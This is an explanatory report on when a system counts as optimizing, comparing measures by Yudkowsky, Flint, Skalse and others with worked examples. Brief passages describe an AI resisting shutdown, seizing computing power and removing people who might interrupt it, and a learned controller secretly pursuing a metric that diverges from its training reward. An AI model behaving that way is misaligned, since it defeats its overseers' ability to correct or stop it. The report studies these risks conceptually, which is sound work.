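# Optimization without a mind: when a system can be described as optimizing an objective

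## The question and the cases used to test it

Optimization means finding, or moving toward, whatever ranks best by some standard. In mathematics and engineering, this usually means that someone writes down a quantity to maximize or minimize, and a method searches for the settings that achieve it. In *Overview of Optimization Problems*, a university slide deck, Johnson counts most business decisions and much of data analysis as optimization in this sense. People also use the word more loosely, as when they say that natural selection optimizes organisms or that a tree optimizes its share of the light, although nobody wrote down a quantity for either and neither has a mind that could hold one. There is no agreed account of what such statements mean or when they are true. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, people tend to feel that they know an optimizing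 system when they see one, but no formal definition has been widely accepted.

Two simple systems illustrate the difficulty. A ball released on the side of a valley rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. A computer program running gradient descent, a standard method for finding low values of a function, starts from a guess, computes the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats until the slope is almost zero. Most people would call the program an optimizer but hesitate to call the ball one, even though both can obey the same equation. In thick syrup, where friction overwhelms momentum, a ball on a gentle slope moves horizontally at a speed proportional to the steepness under it, and gradient descent follows the same rule in short steps. If only the program optimizes, it must differ from the ball in something other than its path. The Dovetail page suggests that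 people hesitate because optimization interests them for being surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither.

### The vocabulary

An objective function gives every option a number, and the task is to make that number as small (or as large) as possible. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) uses the example of a program that computes the square root of two. One suitable objective function is f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. At a first guess of 1, the slope of f is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the guess moves to 1.004. The program repeats this step until the guess settles near 1.414. For the ball, the objective function is the height of the ground at each position.

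A preference ordering contains less information than an objective function, because it ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't specify by how much. The functions (x² − 2)² and |x² − 2| give different numbers but rank every guess identically, so they express the same ordering. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) describes an ordering in which any two outcomes can be compared, ties are allowed, and if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. Altair avoids the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with the ranking in its head, and a ball's positions can be ranked by height without such an agent. The word "objective" on its own covers both functions and orderings.

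A system's state space is the set of all configurations it could be in. For a ball on a track, a state consists of a position and a velocity. Describing the state of five particles bouncing in a box takes thirty numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. A fixed rule, such as the laws of motion, determines the next state from the current one. Mathematicians call the state space together with the rule a dynamical system.

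Some dynamical systems settle into an attractor, which the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary defines as a value or set of values that a system's variables tend toward over enough time. An attractor may be a single resting point or a loop of states, such as the steady swing of a clock's pendulum. The basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states that lead to the attractor. In discussions of optimization, the attractor is usually called the target set.

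The square-root program has two attractors, since −1.414 also squares to 2. With Flint's step size, any guess between 0 and 15 ends at the positive root and any guess between −15 and 0 at the negative one. A guess of exactly 0 does not move, because the slope there is zero, and guesses beyond about 22 diverge, with each step overshooting by more than the last. Flint describes the basin as every number the variable can hold, which is too broad, since even a textbook optimizer works only from some starting points.

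A policy is a rule, possibly random, that determines a system's output for each input. It need not refer to any objective. "Below 19 degrees, switch the heating on; above 21, switch it off" is a policy, and so is a table that lists a move for every chess position.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. Three flips of a fair coin have eight possible sequences, each with probability 1/8. If only the number of heads matters, the probabilities are 1/8 for none, 3/8 for one, 3/8 for two and 1/8 for three. Describing something as optimization usually requires a baseline distribution, which describes what to expect without the supposed optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows this baseline to represent beliefs about the outcome either if nobody acts or under some default action.

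Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all outcomes, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. The eight possible sequences of three fair coin flips have an entropy of 3 bits. The number of heads has an entropy of only about 1.81 bits, because one or two heads are more likely than zero or three. The surprise of a single outcome is −log₂ p, so a one-in-a-million event has a surprise of about 19.9 bits.

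A ball equally likely to start at any of eight spots in a valley has 3 bits of uncertainty in its position, and none once it has rolled to the bottom. The uncertainty cannot physically vanish, and friction transfers it to the surroundings as heat. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, makes the same point with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position when its setting is unknown removes one bit of entropy from it and requires moving one bit elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. This counts as an improvement only because the ordering ranks the switch's positions and does not rank the photon's states.

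### Two senses of "optimizer"

People disagree about what counts as an optimizer partly because the word has two meanings, which Joar Skalse (2019) separates in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. An optimizer can be something that solves a stated optimization problem, such as gradient descent or a linear-program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. It can also be something that reliably pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do. Skalse numbers the two meanings, but this report calls them "solver" and "steerer" because names are easier to keep apart.

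Skalse gives an example of each without the other. Suppose someone wires a linear-program solver to a simulated environment, so that its answers serve as actions. Unless the wiring is especially clever, there is no reason to expect the environment to move in any particular direction, so the machine is a solver but not a steerer. A simple reinforcement-learning agent can work from a table with one number for each action in each situation. It adjusts the numbers as rewards arrive and mostly takes the action with the highest one. In time it steers its environment toward reward, though Skalse holds that it runs no optimization algorithm. This second example is weaker, because picking the largest number in a row could itself count as a tiny search, depending on how much machinery a search requires.

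The distinction was aimed at a style of argument in AI safety. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that searches for the answer to a problem so capably that it finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing people who might interrupt. Skalse thinks this jumps, without explanation, from a program that solves problems to one that steers the world. A program can search very hard for an answer without choosing its output based on how that output will affect the world.

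Replies to Skalse made the difference between solvers and steerers seem smaller but did not eliminate it. Evan Hubinger, a co-author with Skalse of a paper on learned optimizers, agreed that a solver will not generally rewrite itself into a steerer, but noted that a training procedure can turn it into one. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the difference was knowledge of the environment. He argued that if someone encoded how the world works as a logical formula and asked a very powerful solver which actions would achieve some goal, the result would look like a steerer. A more radical objection was that every running solver is already a steerer, since it rearranges the matter of its own computer. Skalse answered with two machines, one that solves large linear programs very fast and one that solves them while trying to stop people from turning it off. The first might be the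 better solver, so the difference between them cannot be one of power. That seems right, and it means that altering some matter while calculating is not enough to make something a steerer. Two months earlier, Abram Demski (2019) had made a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control*, between selecting from candidates that a process can try out and controlling a single course of events as it unfolds.

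Skalse's distinction doesn't settle whether the ball is an optimizer, because nobody gave the ball a problem to solve and it moves almost nothing but itself. The word "optimizer" may be part of the trouble, since it suggests a thing that does the optimizing, and it is hard to say whether that thing would be the ball, the slope or gravity. Dovetail's companion page, *Optimizer*, warns against inferring that there must be such a thing, because on most definitions a system can undergo optimization without containing any part that performs it.

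### The cases

A few examples recur in arguments about the definition of optimization, mostly because each has exposed a problem with someone's proposed definition. Daniel Filan (2018) introduced the bottle cap and the liver to the debate in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, crediting Demski with the bottle cap. Flint discussed several of the physical examples.

- A ball in a valley rolls down until it comes to rest at a low point.
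- A stone lies on a beach and holds together for centuries.
- A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate.
- A liver keeps its owner alive, and so able to earn money.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm.
- A tree grows toward its full size and carries on growing after it loses a branch.
- A satellite circles the Earth, and after a nudge it circles on a different orbit.
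- Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more offspring.
- Gradient descent lowers the value of a function step by step, and in the training of neural networks it adjusts billions of numbers at once.
- A chess engine such as Stockfish chooses moves and beats the best human players.
- A language model continues whatever text it receives, and a different prompt can lead to an entirely different kind of continuation.

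### Four accounts, and why the choice matters

These cases test four accounts of optimization. Yudkowsky (2008) measures optimization by outcome, so a process optimizes to the extent that it reaches states that rank high in some ordering and would be improbable under the baseline. For Flint, a system optimizes when it tends toward a small target set from a broad basin of attraction and continues to do so despite outside changes to it along the way. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Optimization*, treats optimization as a way of viewing a process, which is apt when supposing that the process has a target makes features of the outcome easy to predict. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside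 it.

Calling a system an optimizer implies predictions about situations in which nobody has observed it, so the question is not only about words. Some of these predictions are good. A spectator who has never seen a particular chess position, and has no idea what Stockfish will play in it, can still be confident that Stockfish will beat a human opponent from there. But someone who has watched a thermostat only in winter might describe it as optimizing for a room at 20 degrees, and would then wrongly expect it to cool the room in a heatwave, even if it controls only a boiler. Its winter behavior fits equally well with describing it as a switch that turns on the boiler when the room is cold, and that description would not lead to the same mistake.

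For AI systems, the opposite mistake, failing to notice an optimizer, may be more serious. Filan describes a programmer who uses reinforcement learning to select a controller, a neural network that takes in a percept and returns an action. Unknown to the programmer, the controller itself chooses actions by how well they score on some metric. That metric has so far closely tracked the reward used in training, so nothing in the controller's record looks wrong. If the controller is deployed somewhere the metric and the reward diverge, it will still choose actions by the metric.

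Filan therefore wants a definition that someone could check against a system's source code without running the system. When reviewing the post later, Filan knew of no definition that met this standard. Even a definition that did might not be enough in practice, because a trained neural network's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. For this reason, the Dovetail page treats the definition and a workable method for applying it as separate problems.

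## Optimization as reaching an improbable outcome

A system whose internals can't be read can still be judged by its results alone. Yudkowsky took this approach in 2008, measuring optimization by how small a target the system hits. The first essay on the idea, *Optimization* (a different work from the 2026 page of that name), gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and mixing up just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla is highly optimized in this sense even though faster and safer cars exist.

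The account's main strength is that it assumes little. Yudkowsky writes of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers" partly so that the term covers natural selection, which has no plan and no single location. The account also lets people recognize optimization without knowing its purpose. Explorers who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could tell that something had solved a hard problem in carrying electricity, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

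An improbable outcome of high rank is evidence for some optimization process, but that process need not be a mind. Creationists make a similar argument when they say that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that they wouldn't, but creationists overlook natural selection, which retains useful mutations and accumulates them over billions of years.

### Counting bits

The measure is

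bits = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached).

If only one possible outcome in a million is at least as good as the one reached, the process scores about 19.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million. Each further bit halves that share of outcomes. The logarithm keeps very large numbers manageable, such as the far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters it would take to match Shakespeare. It also means that bits from independent achievements add together, because their shares multiply.

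In a smaller case, four cards numbered 1 to 4 can be laid in a row in 24 ways. The rows are ranked by how many pairs of cards are out of order, so 1 2 3 4 is best and 4 3 2 1, with all six pairs out of order, is worst. Suppose a sorting machine leaves the row 1 2 4 3, which has one pair out of order. Two other rows, 2 1 3 4 and 1 3 2 4, do equally well, and only the perfect row does better. That makes 4 rows out of 24, a share of 1/6, so the machine scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A perfect sort would score about 4.58 bits, the maximum for four cards.

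Biologists reached the same formula earlier. Jack Szostak and coworkers called it functional information and used it for molecules, where the outcomes are possible sequences, ranked by how well each does some job. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) illustrates it with ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Of the 26¹⁰ possible strings, perhaps 1,000 would work, including FIREONMAIN and some misspellings. That comes to about 37 bits, though the chapter gives 36.

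In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland and colleagues extend the measure to minerals, stars and patterned sand. For sand, the "function" might be how strong a disturbance the pattern can withstand. They concede that nobody can calculate the measure for most complex systems, because that requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same concession about real-world problems and treats the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

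### What the observer has to supply

The card machine's 2.58 bits depend on an ordering, a way of counting outcomes and a baseline. In the table, the row of cards is always 1 2 4 3, and only one of these choices changes at a time.

| Choice | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original: fewest pairs out of order, 24 equally likely rows | 4/24 | 2.58 |
| New ordering: most cards in their own place | 7/24 | 1.78 |
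| New ordering: most pairs out of order | 23/24 | 0.06 |
| New counting: seven outcomes, from no pairs out of order to six | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| New baseline: half the time, nobody has shuffled the new pack | 7/12 | 0.78 |

A machine that is good at sorting is very bad at reverse-sorting, so an observer who doesn't know which task it performs has to infer the ordering from its behavior. This works only if there is an ordering. In biology, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Yudkowsky holds that a population going around such a cycle isn't optimizing. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the Dovetail wiki, an ordering alone is enough to tell whether a system is moving up it. Comparing how strongly two systems do so takes more structure, such as a probability measure.

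When outcomes vary continuously, they can't be counted, so the observer has to decide how to spread probability over them. Suppose a machine can cut squares with sides of up to 10 cm, larger squares are better, and it cuts one with 9 cm sides. If all side lengths are equally likely, a tenth of the outcomes are at least as good, and the machine's result counts as 3.3 bits of optimization. If all areas are equally likely, the share is 19/100 and the result counts as 2.4 bits. Choosing how to count outcomes is the same as choosing a baseline, because counting the 24 card rows equally amounts to assuming a fair shuffle.

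The baseline is supposed to leave out the optimizer, and one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that working out how to do this was most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good baseline should reflect that, but anyone who could construct one would already know what makes some tasks harder than others. Another commenter objected that no outcome would surprise an observer who knew everything, so to that observer nothing would be an optimizer. Altair replied that the observer only needs to suppose that no optimizer is present, which is possible even for an observer who knows there is one.

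Altair's reply works only if it is clear which factors the baseline should leave out. If the baseline makes a ball equally likely to stop at any of eight spots in a valley, the ball gets 3 bits for stopping at the lowest. But if the baseline includes the slope and gravity, the ball was certain to stop there and gets none. The formula doesn't determine which baseline is right, so it can't settle whether the ball optimizes.

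Neural networks provide a practical example. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) studied the settings near a trained network's weights, the numbers it has learned. Around small models, settings that do well on a new task are rare, and finding them takes a method such as gradient descent. Around large pretrained models, they are so common that random sampling soon finds promising ones. A large model adapted by random sampling would score few bits against a baseline of random changes to that model, but far more against a baseline of entirely random weights. The difference would reflect the original training.

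People also shift the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that a solution obvious to a human seems probable, and therefore unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. This may be one reason people underrate machines that find such solutions.

### Effort and luck

The formula has no term for the work that went into an outcome. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's first essay pointed out, if time and the number of attempts don't matter, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Blind chance can also score well, given enough attempts. Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) calculates that chance needs 4,096 attempts to produce what looks like 12 bits of optimization, and about 10³⁰ to produce 100 bits.

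Yudkowsky first proposed measuring intelligence by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. This explains why evolution can produce a butterfly, which no engineer can build, and still seem stupid by human standards, since it used billions of years and an entire planet. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division made little sense, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, largely agreed. A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion calculations isn't necessarily as well designed as one that gets 40 bits from one trillion. A blind search would need about a trillion times as many attempts to reach 80 bits as to reach 40. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ranking, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

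In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion Stuart Armstrong started in 2012, one participant argued that the measure already implicitly accounts for the computation used. This is true when the computation happens within the situation being scored, because a robot that deliberates until the building burns down has reached a bad outcome. But the measure leaves out the computation used by a search that runs for years before anyone needs the answer.

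Rarity can also be a poor guide to difficulty. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when treated as a music file. This is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be harder than the second for something that guessed at random and got no feedback except "right" or "wrong".

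That defends the formula by limiting what it measures. Another commenter, on *Measuring Optimization Power*, distinguished between power, which other people can observe through its effects on the world, and effort, which depends on how a particular search works. Bits measure power, which matters to someone threatened by a dangerous process. An engineer choosing between algorithms mostly needs to know about effort.

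An outcome can also be rare and highly ranked by luck. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance scores about 23 bits if it wins. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by scoring actions instead, averaging the bits over all the outcomes an action might lead to. Buying the ticket then scores about two millionths of a bit. But under this rule even a fair shuffle of the four cards averages about 1.04 bits, because every row except the worst scores above zero. A positive average is therefore a sign of optimization only if it exceeds the baseline's own average.

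Repetition is a better test, because a fair shuffle has a 1 in 6 chance of doing as well as the card machine once, but only a 1 in 216 chance three times in a row. The observer must also choose the ordering before seeing the result. Otherwise, anyone can claim that the lottery "wanted" the winning numbers, though Yudkowsky would give such an overcomplicated preference a very low probability from the start.

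Even an improbably good result can be evidence against optimization. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing that any optimizer at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimizer was present, although chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the result than the other, and the formula uses only the probability under chance.

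### Putting numbers on "better"

The measure also uses only the rank of an outcome. With three equally likely outcomes, reaching the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Armstrong discussed this problem in 2012, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave it as a reason to use utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is. A later post, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, adds that ranks alone are enough to identify the best, worst or middle state in a history, but not to take an average over the states.

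Yudkowsky avoided utilities because their raw values can't be meaningfully compared between two systems. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves every preference unchanged, including preferences between gambles. A good measure of optimization should be unaffected by such changes, but such a measure is difficult to construct.

One variant in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the share of probability with a share of expected utility, the probability-weighted average, after measuring every utility from the worst outcome upward. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. By rank it would score 1.58 bits, but this variant gives it less because the second-best outcome is nearly as good. Adding an outcome that never happens can change the score. If that outcome is worth −1,000, the other three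 have almost equal utilities when measured from it, and the score rises to 1.58 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but the formula raises it to the figure based on rank.

John Wentworth's variant turns utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The number of bits by which one action beats another then equals the difference in their expected utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten makes this difference ten times as large, though it changes no preferences.

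MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, listed what they wanted from a measure that compares an action's probabilities with a default distribution:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
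- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- Choosing at random between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with equal chances of 0 and 4 scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is 2.

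The first six requirements conflict with the last. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure satisfying the first six is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and then rescaled. Such a measure adds little to the utilities, so it isn't interesting. Because "interesting" has no formal definition, this is not a strict impossibility theorem. They call the result moderately strong evidence and allow that a subtler choice of scale might still produce something new.

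Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the requirement about random choices. An action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did. This size is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the default distribution and q the new one. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. An action that raises the chance of the good one to 90 percent scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a fair coin to decide between that action and doing nothing makes the chance 70 percent, which scores 0.13 bits, although the average of the two options' scores is 0.37. With an extra term for actions that make things worse, the proposal meets the first five requirements. Oddly, though, making the good outcome certain scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives one.

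Altair questions whether optimization needs utilities. An agent choosing between gambles has to know how much better one outcome is than another, but gradient descent only has to move downhill. On that view, several of the requirements apply specifically to agents, and a measure that also covers evolution and falling balls need not meet them.

### What produced the outcome

None of these variants identifies the part of the world responsible for an outcome. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world for whoever presses it and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits, even though much of the credit presumably belongs to whoever built it.

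A commenter on the first 2008 essay guessed that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet they might build a motor vehicle, but alone on a desert island they would manage a wooden bicycle at best. Yudkowsky answered that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is another reason to talk about processes instead of optimizers. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't settle where the process begins and ends. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue wins a game, the process could be the program during that game, or it could include the years its programmers spent on it.

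One remedy is to imagine the world without some part and see how much worse the outcome becomes. But someone has to choose the part first, and the method credits everything the outcome depends on. For example, a person without a liver would die and earn nothing, so the liver scores as many bits for that person's bank balance as the brain does.

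## Optimization as convergence that survives disturbance

One way to identify optimization is to check whether a whole system still reaches the same outcome when something disturbs it along the way. This test doesn't require deciding which part of the world, such as a liver or a brain, is the optimizer. If someone moves a sleeping dog a few inches, it still finds its water bowl when it wakes. But moving a billiard ball a few inches while the balls are bouncing around changes where they come to rest. *The ground of optimization* uses this difference to distinguish optimizing systems from non-optimizing ones, though the idea goes back to wartime engineering.

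### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to narrow the gap between the current state and a goal.

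Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied this idea to machines and animals. They called behavior purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else in space or time. They admitted that this definition was vague and used negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next, to make it more precise. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock isn't purposeful, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and neither is a gun, which someone can just as easily fire at random. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but moves too fast to use new signals from the frog, so it can't correct its strike if the frog jumps.

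A system with feedback can still miss its target. If a machine steering toward a moving light overshoots, it turns back to correct the error. When each correction overshoots by more than the last, the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the tremor of patients with a brain disease affecting the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

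They also restricted purpose to active behavior, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A ball rolling downhill would presumably be passive. They used "behavior" much more broadly, to include any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that a still object would therefore be "behaving" whenever things moved around it.

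Later writers expressed the idea in terms of dynamical systems. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) requires an individual that reaches its goal to stay there and keep the same goal, which is meant to make the goal an attractor. Staying isn't enough, because a stone also stays where it is, and an attractor must draw in other states too.

### Flint's definition

Under Flint's definition, a system is optimizing if it tends toward a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition doesn't require an error signal or an internal source of energy. The system includes both whatever is doing the optimizing and whatever it acts on, and the definition doesn't require separating the two.

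For example, a sealed chamber might contain builders, food, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, its contents tend toward an arrangement that includes a finished house. If someone removes a wall, the builders replace it. If someone scrambles the atoms until no builders remain, the system has left its basin and no house appears. Flint calls leaving the basin the system's death.

The square-root program shows recovery from a perturbation more exactly. At each step it replaces its estimate x with x − s·4x(x² − 2), where s is the step size. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the program would take more than a thousand steps, but with 0.05 a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.3344, then 1.3929. The table shows what happens if someone overwrites the estimate after the third step.

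| Step | Left alone | Overwritten with 2 | Overwritten with 3 | Overwritten with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3929 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −7.2 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.3344 | −1.3344 | 64.6 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.3929 | −1.3929 | about −54,000 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.4096 | −1.4096 | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Overwriting the estimate with 2 sets the program back three steps, and it then continues along its earlier path. Overwriting it with 3 leads the program to −1.414, which is still in the target set if both square roots are included. Overwriting it with 4 puts the estimate outside the basin, and the program fails in the same way as the machine chasing the light.

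According to Flint, a program that recovers and has time to converge fully gives exactly the same output as if nobody had interfered. The published code stops slightly early, when the slope falls below 10⁻⁸, so runs that approach the root from opposite sides can differ at about the ninth decimal place. Few programs tolerate interference this well. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using, for example, usually produces a wrong answer or a crash.

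### Which systems qualify

A ball rolling into a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, because it ends up at a low point even if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way down. It withstands few other changes, though, and would stop rolling if it became a cube, for instance. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger example, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the lone ball near the weak end.

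A tree is also an optimizing system. In a sealed region 100 meters on each side, almost every possible arrangement of the atoms is a gas. But from any arrangement that contains a living tree or a viable seed, the tree grows toward full size. Removing branches changes its final shape but not this tendency, and a tree cut down at the base can sprout a new trunk.

The bottle cap and the stone don't qualify, because their target sets are no smaller than their basins. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to return. The satellite doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push. Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a loop, but this is a mistake, since nearby orbits don't converge on the satellite's orbit. Whether a satellite qualifies also depends on the satellite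 and the target. Air resistance brings low satellites down to Earth from a wide range of orbits, and a satellite with thrusters can return to its orbit after a small push.

The billiard table is Flint's other negative case, because moving one ball changes the final arrangement. This is right if a state consists only of the balls' positions. But Flint allows changes to the velocity of the ball in the valley, and if states include velocities here too, friction brings the billiard balls to rest from almost any start. The states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny share of all states. The balls can stop in many different arrangements, but full-grown trees can also have many different shapes. Treating the two cases differently requires a reason to group full-grown trees, but not resting balls, into one target set, and the definition doesn't supply one.

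Flint rejects the question of whether a liver is an optimizer. A person who is trying to earn money and the economy together form an optimizing system that needs the person's liver, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This approach avoids treating the liver as an optimizer of the person's bank balance, but it is less helpful to someone who has found an unwanted tendency in an AI system and wants to know which part to change.

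### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three scales on which Flint compares optimizing systems. It depends on how many kinds of perturbation a system can survive and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but probably not after someone corrupts the memory that holds its driving program.

Duality is the extent to which a system divides into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dual. The system usually recovers if someone moves the vase, but many tiny changes to the robot would disable it. A tree has no such division. Its DNA is not a separate engine, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Fragility is a useful clue to where the engine is,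 but not a reliable test, because an AI system running on many servers might be the engine and still survive the loss of one.

Retargetability measures how small a change can make the system converge on a different target. Turning a dial retargets a thermostat, and reversing one sign in a robot's code could make the robot push a ball to the top of a hill instead of the bottom. Without a robot, the landscape itself would have to change for the ball to end up somewhere else. Trees are in between, since growing differently shaped leaves would require the same genetic change in all of a tree's cells. Flint suggests that a system whose target can be changed without making it less robust may be close to what people mean by an agent.

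The same change can make a system more robust on one scale and less robust on another. Adding a robot to the valley protects the ball from barriers, but it also creates many new ways for a tiny change, such as one flipped bit in the robot's memory, to make the system fail. An overall robustness score would have to weigh these effects against each other, and Flint gives no rule for doing so.

### Attractors and Lyapunov functions

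A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argued that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant because the target set is an attractor. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, it doesn't matter whether the system started in a given state or was pushed there. This is correct for a single push that keeps the system in the basin. But the words still matter when pushes come so often that the system never has time to recover. They also matter when someone puts a barrier across the valley, because that changes the rule of motion unless the description of a state includes barriers.

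The standard way to prove that a system converges is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state in the basin. This number never rises as the system moves on its own. If it also keeps falling until the system reaches the target set, then under mild conditions the system must converge to that set.

For the ball, height doesn't work, because the ball rolls past the bottom and up the other side. Total energy does. If m is the ball's mass, h its height, v its speed and g the strength of gravity, its energy is roughly

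E = mgh + ½mv²,

leaving out the energy of its spin. With a friction force of cv, where c is a positive constant, E changes at a rate of −cv², so it falls whenever the ball is moving. A ball that stops for an instant on a slope starts moving again, so its energy continues to fall until it settles at the bottom. In thick syrup the ball can't build up speed and coast uphill, so height alone is enough.

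For the square-root program, the objective function (x² − 2)² serves as a Lyapunov function. In the undisturbed run, its first four values are 1, 0.31, 0.048 and 0.0036. Overwriting the estimate with 2 raises the value to 4, and the program's next step lowers it to 0.31. A perturbation can raise the value, but inside the basin the program's own steps lower it. Overwriting the estimate with 4 raises the value to 196 and takes the estimate out of the basin, so the next step increases the value to about 2,484.

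When a system has a Lyapunov function, its convergence can be described as minimization, because the system behaves as if it were lowering that function. Any system that reaches its target set in a finite number of steps and stays there has such a function, since the number of steps remaining falls by one each time. Mathematicians have proved similar results for smooth systems that approach a stable attractor without reaching it. The function exists because the system converges, so its existence isn't evidence that the system contains an objective. The function also isn't unique. As a ball settles, its energy and the time it has left to settle both fall, but a state with more energy can have less time left.

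### Metal bars and entropy

If a metal bar is hot at one end, heat flows along it until its temperature is uniform. If someone then heats the other end, the temperature evens out again. Uniform temperature is a narrow target, and the bar reaches it from nearly any starting pattern of temperatures that doesn't melt it. The bar therefore meets Flint's definition, although hardly anyone would call it an optimizer.

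The bar is weak on only some of the scales, so calling it a weak case, like the ball, is only a partial reply. If someone saws a piece off the bar, the temperature of the rest will still even out, whereas losing a small piece of a computer may stop an AI program. Retargetability better separates the bar from the AI program, because no tiny change would make the bar gather its heat at one end.

A stricter reply is to count only systems far from equilibrium, meaning roughly those that a continuing flow of energy keeps going. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports that Heylighen, who also understands goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor, restricts it in this way. The restriction excludes the bar and the ball but keeps the tree. It also excludes Lenia, a simulated world whose lifelike patterns recover from some disturbances, because Lenia has no obvious energy variable.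 Whether a simulated creature has goals would then depend on whether its programmer had included energy, which seems the wrong basis for deciding.

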